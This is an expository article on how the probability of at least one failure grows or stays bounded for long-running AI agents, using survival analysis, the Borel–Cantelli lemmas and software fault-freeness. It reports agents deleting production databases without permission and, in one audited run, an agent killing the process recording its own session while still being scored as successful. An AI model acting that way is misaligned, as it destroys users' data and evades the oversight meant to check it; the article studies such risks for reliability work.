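# Bounded and compounding failure probability in long-running AI agents

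## What it means for an agent to fail at least once over many tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, writing code, using login credentials and calling outside services. Suppose a company has an agent handle customer requests with no planned end date, and the agent fails each request independently with probability 0.001. That is a good agent by most standards, and it will probably get through a day of 100 requests without a failure. Over 1,000 requests, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, and over 10,000 it is almost certain to.

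Work on bounded and compounding failure probability concerns how this chance of at least one failure changes as the agent keeps running. For some agents it approaches one, while for others it levels off at a lower value, leaving a real chance that the agent never fails however long it runs. A low failure rate on each request is not enough to determine which will happen. The difference matters most where a single failure would be very damaging, for instance where the agent has the power to delete the company's records.

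### Terms

A step is one action or decision by the agent, such as a search, an edit or a tool call. A task is a series of steps that counts as a success or a failure at its end. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, requires every task to have a checkable completion criterion, for example that an itinerary satisfies stated constraints. Without such a criterion, nobody can tell whether the task failed, so the probability of failure has little meaning.

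An error is a wrong step that the agent or someone else may still correct. A failure is the unwanted outcome being counted, either a failed task or a forbidden action, and it cannot be undone once it has occurred. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. It calls the cause of an error a fault, and notes that many errors never lead to a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to agents built on large language models (LLMs). Under its definitions, a malformed tool call may be an error from which the agent recovers, while an unauthorised disclosure is a failure whatever the final answer looks like.

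The tasks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The cumulative failure probability F(n) is the probability of at least one failure in the first n tasks. The survival probability S(n) is the probability of no failure in those tasks, so S(n) = 1 − F(n). The hazard h_k is the probability of failing at task k given no earlier failure. The hazard at task 500 therefore describes only agents that completed the first 499 tasks without failing, which may be more reliable than the average agent. These terms come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or breakdown. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) gives the standard definitions in much the same form.

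### The formula for a constant failure probability

Assume that every task fails with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one task has no bearing on any other. The agent gets through one task with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence

F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To find where F(n) reaches one half for p = 0.001, solve 0.999^n = 0.5. That gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 692.8, so the agent passes the halfway mark at its 693rd task. Other values follow the same way:

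| Tasks n | F(n) for p = 0.001 | F(n) for p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 693 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

The probability in the row for 1,000 tasks is about 63%, not 100%, even though a run of 1,000 tasks with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure on each has one failure on average. The average is one because runs with two or more failures balance the roughly 37% of runs with none.

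The right-hand column shows the effect of making p ten times smaller. The better agent reaches a 63% chance of at least one failure at 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000, and a 50% chance at 6,932 instead of 693. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the number of tasks an agent can do before F(n) reaches any chosen level is roughly proportional to 1/p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same relation for the steps inside a task and draw the optimistic conclusion that once a model is already accurate, a small further gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task it can finish. They are right, but for any fixed p above zero, F(n) still goes to one as n grows, because (1 − p)^n shrinks to zero.

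All of this also applies outside AI. *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis* (2013) gives the continuous-time version for devices that break at a constant rate, where the probability of having failed is small early on and converges to one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) fits a constant failure rate to agents on research-engineering tasks. The formula also applies to the steps within a task. Wang and colleagues calculate that if a task needs every step to be right, and each is right with probability 0.99, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

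### The two cases

F(n), the probability that the agent fails at least once in n tasks, can never decrease as n grows, because later successes don't undo an earlier failure. It also can't exceed one, so it must converge to a limit, which is the probability that the agent ever fails. The failure probability is bounded if this limit is below one and compounds toward certainty if the limit is exactly one.

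If an agent has a constant hazard of p = 0.001 per task, its probability of failing at least once in n tasks, F(n), approaches 1 as n grows. F(n) stays bounded for an agent whose hazard is also 0.001 on the first task but halves with every task after that, to 0.0005, then 0.00025, and so on. Its F(n) is about 0.2% after ten tasks and still about 0.2% after ten billion. The two agents can't be distinguished on the first task because their hazards are the same.

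A bounded failure probability can still be unacceptably high. If an agent fails its first task with probability 0.9 and can never fail afterwards, its failure probability is bounded at 0.9. An agent with a constant p of one in a billion will almost certainly fail eventually, yet after a million tasks it has only a 0.1% chance of having failed. For a run of known length n, F(n) is the relevant measure. The limit starts to matter when the length is not fixed, or when the run is so long that n times p is no longer small.

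### Quantities that people confuse with F(n)

F(n) is most often confused with the error rate per task, which is strictly a failure rate, the probability that any one task fails. Two agents can have the same error rate per task but very different values of F(n). Suppose the first agent fails each task independently with probability 0.001. The second is drawn at random from a batch in which one agent in every thousand has a defect that makes it fail every task, while the others cannot fail. The second agent's probability of failing any given task is also 0.001. After 1,000 tasks, F(n) is 63% for the first agent and still 0.1% for the second.

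The expected number of failures, meaning the average count over many similar runs, does not separate these two agents, because after 1,000 tasks it is one for both. It can also be finite when failure is certain. Suppose the first agent runs until it fails, and its engineers then fix the cause so thoroughly that it never fails again. Over an endless run the expected number of failures is exactly one, yet F(n) still goes to one. F(n) can never exceed the expected number of failures in n tasks, because each run with at least one failure adds at least one to the count. An expected total below one over the whole endless run therefore guarantees a bounded F(n). *Raven* (2026), a paper on composing agents out of smaller systems, uses a closely related bound, in which the failure probability of a whole plan is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of its steps. Its proof does not assume independence.

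Then there is the share of tasks that fail in the long run. An agent can improve for ever, so that this share falls to zero, and still be certain to fail at some point. Let it fail task k, independently of the rest, with probability 1/(999 + k). It starts at one in a thousand, is at about one in two thousand after a thousand tasks, and keeps getting better. Its survival probability is

S(n) = (999/1,000) × (1,000/1,001) × … × ((998 + n)/(999 + n)) = 999/(999 + n),

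because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. F(n) reaches 50% at 999 tasks and 99.9% at about a million. In that million tasks one would expect only about seven failures, a share of 0.0007%. A manager watching the monthly failure rate would see nothing but good news.

F(n) also describes a stream of tasks that generally differ from one another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines an all-runs-succeed score (often written pass^k) for repeated runs of the same task, so F(n) is not 1 minus that score.

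### What to count as a failure

An agent has a separate function F(n) for each outcome one might count as a failure. Suppose an agent botches one answer in a hundred and deletes a live database once in a million tasks. After 1,000 tasks, the probability of at least one botched answer is 99.996%, and the probability of at least one deletion is 0.1%. A botched answer need not be a concern if the user can see that it is bad and ask again, but asking again may not restore a deleted database. Wang and colleagues write that "a sent message stays sent", whereas an operator can reset a test database.

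In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted data from a production database, which real users depend on. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, calling this "unacceptable" and announcing an automatic separation of development and production databases. *'I violated every principle I was given'*, published in Live Science, reports a similar case from April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, said that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

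The PocketOS case also shows why failure has to be defined beforehand. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway restored the data within days, apparently in full. The case still counts as a failure if the event is an agent deleting live data without permission, but not if it is permanent loss of customer data. Under the narrower definition, the hazard also depends on how long the cloud provider keeps deleted files, which has nothing to do with the model. Either definition is workable as long as it isn't changed after the fact.

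An agent can complete a task and still do damage, so estimating F(n) for irreversible harm requires looking for the harm itself instead of counting the failed tasks that benchmarks record. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a safety audit of agents' runs that flagged 65 unsafe actions. None of them was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

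### Which assumptions can go

The simple formula assumes that p is constant, that failures are independent and, when applied to steps, that the agent does not recover from errors. All three assumptions can be dropped.

The simple formula assumes that p is the same for every task. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead give each query its own probability p_i of producing a harmful output, so the chance of at least one such output is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). They are concerned that developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy to billions. If requests are independent draws from an unchanging mix, the simple formula remains exact with p as the average. For example, if one request in a hundred fails with probability 0.1 and the rest never fail, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks is still 63%. A trend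 in the probabilities over time does change the result, as the halving hazard showed.

Independence can go as well, once hazards take the place of plain failure probabilities. Surviving n tasks means surviving the first, then the second given the first, and so on, so that

S(n) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n)

whatever the dependence between tasks. Wang and colleagues give this as the general form for a failure that is final. In the batch with one defective agent per thousand, h_1 is 0.001 and every later hazard is zero, because an agent that survives its first task has shown itself to be sound. The product stays at 0.999. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which argues for giving agents more deterministic environments, makes the corresponding point about chains of steps. When failures cluster in bad sessions, long chains can succeed more often than the product of the average success rates would suggest,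 and in the limit the success rate is the share of sessions in which no step can fail.

Sinha and colleagues assume in their derivation that any single wrong step makes the task fail, but they note that real models may correct their mistakes. In their experiments, accuracy per step also fell as runs got longer, which breaks the assumption that it is constant. The product formula still holds in both cases. An error that the agent repairs in time never becomes a failure, so the hazard already accounts for it, and declining accuracy appears as a rising h_k. If no task is certain to fail, F(n) stays bounded away from 1 exactly when the hazards are summable, meaning that h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + … is finite.

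## The condition that separates the two cases

Whether the failure probability stays bounded depends on whether the hazards are summable. The proof starts from the product formula for S(n) and takes a few lines of algebra.

### Where the product formula comes from

To get through n tasks without a failure, an agent has to get through the first n − 1 and then succeed at task n as well, so

S(n) = S(n − 1) × (1 − h_n).

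Applying the same step to S(n − 1), and so on down to S(0) = 1, gives the product formula S(n) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n), an instance of the chain rule of probability.

This does not require the tasks to be independent. Suppose an agent keeps notes from one task to the next and fails the first task with probability 0.1. If it succeeds, its notes are good and it fails the second task with probability 0.02. If it fails, its notes are corrupt and it fails the second task with probability 0.5. The chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2%. The 0.5 doesn't affect this result, because a run that failed the first task has already failed. The overall probability of failing the second task is 6.8%, but multiplying 0.9 by 0.932 gives 83.9%, which is wrong because it ignores the dependence between the tasks.

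### Why the sum decides

Assume that every hazard is below one. (If some h_k equals one, no agent gets past task k, and S(n) is zero from there on.)

Suppose first that the hazards have an infinite sum. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x), because the straight line 1 − x touches the curve e^(−x) at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Applying this to each factor of the product gives

S(n) ≤ e^(−(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)).

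As n grows, the sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero. S(n) therefore also shrinks to zero, which means failure is certain in the long run.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Multiplying out two factors gives (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this with more factors shows that the product is never less than one minus the sum of the hazards. If the hazards add up to 0.3, the agent therefore survives forever with probability at least 0.7. If they add up to 5, this lower bound is −4, which is no help. But because the sum is finite, there is some task m after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. An agent that reaches m then survives everything afterwards with probability at least one half. The probability of reaching m, S(m), is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Hence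 S(n) never drops below S(m)/2, and F(n) is bounded.

The same two inequalities also give an estimate of F(n). If the hazards up to task n add up to H, then F(n) lies between 1 − e^(−H) and H. When H is small, these bounds are nearly equal, so F(n) is approximately H.

### Three agents that start at 1%

Consider three agents that all fail their first task with probability 0.01. The hazard of one stays at 0.01. Another has hazard 0.01/k at task k, so 0.5% at the second task and 0.01% at the hundredth. The last has hazard 0.01/k², which is already down to 0.0001% at the hundredth task. Their cumulative failure probabilities are:

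| Tasks n | Hazard 0.01 | Hazard 0.01/k | Hazard 0.01/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 69 | 50% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | about 100% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 10^30 | about 100% | 50% | 1.6% |
| No end | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |

For the constant agent, F(n) passes 50% at the 69th task. For the 0.01/k² agent, F(n) levels off because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite (π²/6, about 1.645), so the agent's hazards add up to about 0.0164. The estimate above then puts the limit of F(n) between 1.63% and 1.65%, and Euler's product formula for the sine gives the limit exactly, at about 1.64%.

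The 0.01/k agent is certain to fail eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, though it grows extremely slowly. For large n, the agent's probability of surviving n tasks is close to 0.994 × n^(−0.01), which falls to one half only at about 7 × 10^29 tasks. Such an agent that had done a billion tasks a second since the Big Bang would have about a 46% chance of having failed.

A falling hazard therefore keeps the total risk bounded only if it falls fast enough, and doubling the length of the run shows how fast that is. When the 0.01/k agent goes from n tasks to 2n, it faces n extra tasks, each with a hazard between 0.01/n and half of that, which adds up to roughly 0.7% whatever n is. The risk between its thousandth and two-thousandth tasks is the same as between its millionth and two-millionth. An endless run contains infinitely many doublings, so the summed hazard grows without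 limit. For the 0.01/k² agent, each doubling adds about half as much risk as the one before, so the sum is finite.

This gives a rough rule for a team that keeps improving its agent. If the team cuts the hazard by 40% every time the number of completed tasks doubles, each doubling still adds more risk than the last (twice as many tasks at 0.6 times the hazard), and eventual failure is certain. If it cuts the hazard by 60%, each doubling adds less risk than the last, and the total stays bounded. A cut of exactly half gives the 0.01/k agent.

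For practical purposes, though, the 0.01/k agent belongs with the bounded one. Over a million tasks, it is much less likely to fail than the constant agent, even though the two are in the same theoretical class. It would also be less likely to fail than a bounded agent whose limit was 20%.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Probability textbooks usually present this dividing line as the two Borel-Cantelli lemmas. These concern the number of failures in a stream of tasks that continues after a failure. They use the probability P(A_k) that the agent fails task k, regardless of what happened earlier, whereas the product formula uses the hazard.

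**First lemma.** If P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … is finite, then with probability one only finitely many failures occur.

**Second lemma.** If that sum is infinite and the failures are independent of one another, then with probability one infinitely many failures occur.

Durham University's *Probability II* lecture notes prove both lemmas. In the first, the chance of any failure from task n onwards is at most the sum of the failure probabilities from n onwards, which shrinks to zero as n grows because the total is finite. This proof doesn't require independence. In the second, independence makes the chance of no failure from task n onwards a product, and the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) shows that this product is zero for every n because the probabilities have an infinite sum.

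The first lemma also shows that the agent will eventually stop failing, but it doesn't bound F(n). For example, the agent whose engineers repair it permanently after its first failure is still certain to fail, even though its plain probabilities sum to exactly one. The second lemma also shows that, when tasks are independent, an agent that is certain to fail will fail infinitely often. This includes the 0.01/k agent if its failures are independent, although the intervals between them soon become extremely long.

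Harvard University's *Probability Theory*, a 2026 course handout, uses Kolmogorov's zero–one law to show that if failures are independent, the probability of infinitely many failures is either zero or one. The probability of at least one failure can still settle at 1.6% or any other value.

The second lemma need not hold without independence. Durham University's notes give the simplest case, in which every A_k is the same event. The batch with one defective agent in a thousand is an example. The plain failure probability is 0.001 at every task, so the sum is infinite, yet 99.9% of agents never fail. Both sets of notes also give a subtler case, adapted here to agents. Each agent gets a random score X between 0 and 1 and fails task k whenever X is below 1/(k + 1). The plain probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite. But an agent that passes the first task has a score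 of at least 1/2 and can never fail afterwards, so F(n) is 50% for every n. The hazards give this result directly, since h_1 is 1/2 and all the others are zero.

Mathematicians have weakened the independence condition in several ways. *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel–Cantelli Lemma* compares some of these and credits Erdős and Rényi with showing that pairwise independence is enough, meaning that any two of the events are independent even if larger groups are not. Pairwise independence is still a strong assumption for an agent whose mistakes can stay in its memory. Paul Lévy's version drops independence altogether and replaces each P(A_k) with the probability of failing given everything that has happened so far.

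### Certain failure from a lower bound on the hazard

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a proposition about AI agents. The paper is about agents that break a safety rule because the user stated it many turns earlier, such as an agent that deletes emails without asking, long after its user told it to ask first. GPT-5.5 broke rules this way in 11.5% of the cases on the paper's benchmark.

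The unit of analysis is the safety-critical opportunity, a moment when the agent could do something forbidden, rather than a task or a turn of conversation. The hazard at each opportunity may depend on the complete history up to then: the conversation, the tool outputs and the state of the files. It might be 0.0001 after a short exchange and 0.05 after a long one. A safe history contains no violation.

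The proposition assumes fixed numbers ε_1, ε_2, ε_3, … such that on every safe history the hazard at opportunity k is at least ε_k. Shen and colleagues prove that if the ε_k have an infinite sum, the agent commits a violation with probability one.

1. To be safe after opportunity k, the agent must have been safe after k − 1 and then avoid a violation. Whatever the history, it avoids one with probability at most 1 − ε_k. So the probability of being safe after k is at most (1 − ε_k) times the probability of being safe after k − 1.
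2. The agent starts out safe. Repeating the first step from there, the probability of being safe after n opportunities is at most (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_n).
3. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−(ε_1 + … + ε_n)), which goes to zero because the sum is infinite.
4. An agent that is safe for ever is also safe after n opportunities, for every n. The probability of being safe for ever is therefore below every one of these shrinking numbers, and must be zero.

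This is the infinite-sum half of the earlier proof with lower bounds in place of the hazards, and Shen and colleagues describe it as elementary. One can apply it without knowing the exact hazards. For example, if the hazard is at least 0.001 on every safe history, the chance of a violation within 1,000 opportunities is at least 63%, however the opportunities depend on one another.

The bound does not have to hold on *every* safe history. The hazard h_k is an average over all safe histories leading to task k, and failure is certain whenever these averages have an infinite sum, even if a few histories carry no risk at a particular moment.

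Shen and colleagues also derive a version for long contexts. If the hazard is at least some ε_0 > 0 whenever the context exceeds a certain length, an agent that stays above that length and keeps meeting safety-critical opportunities will eventually commit a violation. They don't assume that longer contexts always raise the hazard, and they note that the conclusion can fail if someone resets the context or restates the rule.

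Their appendix includes a counterexample showing that positive hazards alone are not enough to make failure probability approach one. In it, the opportunities are independent, with hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every hazard is above zero, but they sum to one, and the survival probability levels off at about 29%. F(n) therefore levels off at about 71%, which is bounded but unacceptably high. They also point out that an agent may enter a region of states in which a verified argument shows violations to be impossible, and all later hazards are then zero.

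The proposition concerns lower bounds on the hazard, and upper bounds work differently. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, analyse the software that sits between a model and its tools. They start from a design that is provably safe while certain assumptions hold, and let ε_t be an upper bound on the chance that an assumption breaks at step t, given the history. The chance of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps is then at most the sum of the ε_t over those steps, again without assuming independence. They note that a constant positive ε_t gives no guarantee for an endless run. It doesn't prove that the agent will eventually fail either, as a lower bound of 0.001 per step would, because a hazard of at most 0.001 per step could be zero at every step.

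### Does every agent have a minimum hazard?

One could use the proposition to argue that every real agent eventually fails: nothing engineers make is perfect, so every real agent has some fixed minimum hazard, and a fixed minimum added up forever is infinite. The conclusion follows from the premise, so the argument depends on whether every real agent does have such a minimum.

Justifying a fixed minimum hazard requires a reason why the hazard can't keep falling toward zero. The usual defence, that something could go wrong on any task, shows at most that every hazard is above zero. The hazards 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … are all above zero, but they eventually fall below any positive number.

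The best reason I can offer on the premise's behalf comes from how language models generate text.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a fixed model with a limited context window as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The state is the text in the window. There are finitely many possible texts because the vocabulary and the window are both finite. Once the window is full, the chain enters a set of states that it never leaves, and because the chain is finite, it returns to every state in that set again and again. If one of those states contains a forbidden command, the model will eventually write that command. The fixed minimum exists because the smallest of finitely many positive probabilities is also positive.

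That minimum can be extremely small. Suppose the forbidden command is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model gives each token a probability of at least one in a million. The guaranteed minimum is then 10^(−120) per attempt, and an agent with that hazard would reach a 50% chance of failure after roughly 10^120 attempts. Durham University's notes give the similar example of a monkey typing at random on a 50-key typewriter. The monkey is certain to type "banana" eventually, but after a million blocks of six letters, the chance that no block spells the word is still above 99.99%.

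The Markov-chain argument also depends on conditions that real agents often don't meet:

- The model has to stay the same, whereas developers replace and retrain models.
- Every token needs a positive probability. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, which makes their probability exactly zero.
- The state has to be finite. An agent also receives messages from outside and may write to files that grow without limit, and infinitely many positive hazards need not have a positive minimum.
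- Writing the command has to amount to carrying it out. If the agent's login has no permission to delete the database, the model can write the deletion command every day without deleting anything.

The last of these is the most promising way to make the premise false, and the guard that Shen and colleagues propose relies on this kind of check. Zhong and Zhu argue that a worst-case proof within correctly specified limits is stronger evidence than a low observed failure rate. However, a proof of zero hazard is only as reliable as its description of the system, because it doesn't cover types of failure left out of the specification. Zhong and Zhu treat such an omission as a specification error, and add that nobody can assign it a probability without a further model.

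A system can also avoid a fixed minimum hazard even when each of its parts has one. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that disappears with a fixed probability in each period, and so is certain to disappear eventually. If it keeps making copies that perish independently, it has a positive chance of surviving forever, and the number of copies only needs to grow logarithmically with time. In a simplified case, suppose each copy perishes with probability 0.1 per period and the survivors replace any lost copies before the next period. With N copies, the probability that all of them perish in the same period is 0.1^N. If the system starts with two copies and adds two more each time the number of periods grows tenfold, it has 14 by the millionth period. If N instead grows smoothly as 2 + 2 log₁₀ k, the hazard at period k is exactly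 0.01/k², the same as for the bounded agent in the table.

This result depends on the copies failing independently. Fourteen copies of one language model that share a blind spot may all make the same mistake at once, and the hazard then cannot fall below the probability of that shared mistake. *Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes surviving by "being many" from surviving by "being smart", and finds that relying on intelligence runs into problems when the subject can modify itself. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory faces this difficulty, since a change that lowers its hazard could be followed by a later one that raises it.

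So the premise is plausible for an unchanging agent that acts somewhat randomly and is always able to do the forbidden thing, but it is not true of every possible agent.

The minimum doesn't have to be the same for all agents. Suppose each agent in a large fleet has its own constant failure probability, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. No positive number lies below all of these probabilities, but each agent is still certain to fail eventually. For an agent picked at random, S(n) is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, and the hazard is 1/(k + 1). The hazard among the surviving agents falls steadily even though no agent improves, because the least reliable ones tend to fail first. F(n) can stay bounded in a fleet of unchanging agents only if some share of them have a failure probability of exactly zero.

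## A chance of having no fault at all

Engineers who assess safety-critical software rarely promise that a program has a failure probability of exactly zero. Some of them do, however, estimate how likely it is. A program fails because of a fault in its design, such as a wrong comparison or a case that nobody thought of, and if it contains no such fault, its ten-thousandth use is as safe as its first. (Hardware can still wear out, but that is a separate calculation.)

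Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this property "perfection", meaning that the software will not fail however long it runs. They avoid "correctness" because a program can match its specification while the specification is wrong. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prefer "fault-freeness" and count only faults that would break a safety requirement in the intended use, so a fault-free program may still be slow or ugly. An agent is likewise fault-free with respect to a particular failure, such as deleting live data, if it cannot cause that failure in the given conditions of use.

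### The survival formula

Let P be the probability that a system is fault-free, and suppose that a faulty system fails each task independently with probability q. A system can get through n tasks without a failure in two ways. Either it is fault-free, which has probability P and makes survival certain, or it is faulty and gets lucky n times in a row, which has probability (1 − P)(1 − q)^n. Adding these gives

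S(n) = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) derive the formula in this form in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* and point out that P is a floor on the probability of no failure and does not depend on n. The other term shrinks toward zero as the tasks accumulate, so F(n) rises toward 1 − P but never exceeds it. This holds for every value of q, so one can use the floor without knowing how often a faulty system would fail.

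For long runs, a high probability of having no faults can be a much easier target than a low failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine a system that will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could show either that its failure rate is at most one in 100,000 demands or that it has a 90% probability of being fault-free. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) had earlier compared three systems with very different lifetimes. The last column below gives the highest failure rate at which each would still have a 90% chance of never failing.

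| System | Uses in its lifetime | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system, 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 1 in 570 |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners, 300 flights a year each for 30 years | 3.6 million | 1 in 34 million |
| Critical system in a million cars, 300 trips a year each for 10 years | 3 billion | 1 in 28 billion |

Testing could plausibly establish the rate in the top row, but hardly the rate in the bottom row. A 90% probability of having no faults would be enough for all three systems. But Bertolino and Strigini think that even moderate confidence that a program has no faults is very difficult to obtain, except perhaps for extremely simple programs.

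### Two agents with the same risk on the first task

Suppose agent A fails each task independently with probability 0.001. Agent B is fault-free with probability 0.9, and otherwise fails each task independently with probability 0.01. B's chance of failing its first task is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, the same as A's.

| Tasks n | F(n) for agent A | F(n) for agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
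| 10 | 1.00% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% |
| No end | 100% | 10% |

After ten tasks, A and B are still almost equally likely to have failed. After 1,000, A has probably failed, while B's probability of failure has almost reached its limit of 10%.

As with the pair of agents in the first section, the expected number of failures doesn't distinguish A from B, because B fails only in the 10% of cases where it is faulty. The batch with one defective agent in a thousand is an extreme case of the same formula, with P = 0.999 and q = 1.

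B is the better choice for a long run in which a single failure would be ruinous. But if B is faulty, it is ten times as likely as A to fail on every task. Strigini and Povyakalo consider flight software with B's numbers (a 10% chance of being faulty and, if so, a 1% chance of failure per flight) and expect that people would find it unacceptable. They would also want evidence that the software would not fail too often if it were faulty. Bertolino and Strigini cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A high P does not help the owner of such a system, though passing a single realistic test is enough to rule out a fault that always causes failure.

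### A falling hazard without any improvement

Agent B's hazard falls from 0.001 at the first task to about 0.0004 at the 101st and about one in 21 million at the 1,001st. Someone who saw only these figures could mistake the decline for learning from experience.

If 1,000 agents like B are built separately and 100 of them are faulty, about 63 of the faulty agents will have failed and dropped out after 100 tasks each. That leaves 937 agents, 37 of them faulty, and each of the 37 still fails 1% of its tasks. After 1,000 tasks, the chance that even one faulty agent remains is below 1%. The hazard falls because the faulty agents drop out, although no agent has improved. Over an endless run, B's hazards add up to about 0.105, so they are summable.

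Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, note that released prisoners become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This need not mean that any individual's risk declines. Some may be reformed and others incorrigible, each group with a constant risk. The incorrigible return to prison sooner, so those still out are increasingly the reformed. In the paper's numerical example, 80% of the population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest has 0.01, so the overall hazard starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01. In a fleet of agents with these hazards, every agent would eventually fail. B's failure probability is bounded because its sturdier group has a hazard of zero.

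Vaupel and Yashin also give a case in which 5% of the population is immune and everyone else's risk keeps rising. The overall hazard rises and then falls. A fleet of agents could therefore look safer every month while each faulty agent was getting worse.

The same thing happens with machines. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) recounts Frank Proschan's study of the air-conditioning systems on Boeing 720 aircraft. The intervals between failures on each plane were consistent with a constant failure rate, which could differ from plane to plane. When Proschan pooled the intervals from all the planes, the failure rate appeared to fall over time.

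Proschan could separate the planes because he had several failures from each. Times of first failure alone would not have been enough, as *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) notes for human mortality, where survival figures for a whole population cannot distinguish selection from a real decline in individual risk. The agent from the first section that fails task k with probability 1/(999 + k) shows how complete the ambiguity can be. That agent does improve, and its survival probability is 999/(999 + n). Now take a fleet of agents that never improve, whose failure rates q are spread between 0 and 1 with density 999(1 − q)^998. Their average rate is one in a thousand, and for an agent picked at random from the fleet

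S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n × 999(1 − q)^998 dq = 999/(999 + n).

The two survival curves are identical, so to tell the cases apart, one would have to let agents continue after their first failure and see whether the same ones kept failing.

### Why the failure rate has to be exactly zero

In a run with no end, even an extremely reliable agent will eventually fail unless its failure rate is exactly zero. Suppose that a fleet contains agents with many different constant failure rates q. For any cut-off above zero, such as one in a million, all the agents above it will eventually fail, so the long-run surviving share cannot be larger than the share at or below the cut-off. Since the cut-off can be as close to zero as we like, S(n) converges to the share of agents with q = 0. If the rates have a continuous spread, that share is zero, even if the spread reaches down to zero. For a uniform spread from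 0 to 1, S(n) is the integral of (1 − q)^n over that range, which gives the 1/(n + 1) of the last section.

Bunching the failure rates near zero delays failure but doesn't prevent it. The very slow agent in the last section, with hazard 0.01/k, has the same survival probability as a fleet of unchanging agents whose rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 0.99. About half the agents in that fleet have failure rates below 10^(−30), but the probability that a randomly chosen one eventually fails is still one.

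In practice, a failure rate close to zero may be enough. Suppose agent B, when it isn't faulty, fails one task in a million instead of none. F(n) is then 10.1% at 1,000 tasks, 19% at 100,000 and 67% at a million. Someone who plans to run it for 1,000 tasks can ignore the difference. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness", because even a product with a long record without failures may have a tiny failure rate that nobody has noticed.

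The argument extends to exchangeable sequences of tasks, in which changing the order of the tasks does not change the probability of any pattern of results. For example, a failure followed by two successes is as likely as two successes followed by a failure. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has the same probabilities as a two-stage process in which we draw a failure rate q at random once, and then each task fails independently with probability q. The theorem covers agents A and B and all the fleets above. S(n) is then the average of (1 − q)^n over the possible values of q, so for exchangeable tasks F(n) is bounded if and only if there is a positive probability that q is exactly zero.

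The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose a tester mixes one impossible task with nine easy ones in random order. The ten tasks are exchangeable and the agent is certain to fail exactly once, but no mixture of constant failure rates produces exactly one failure in ten every time.

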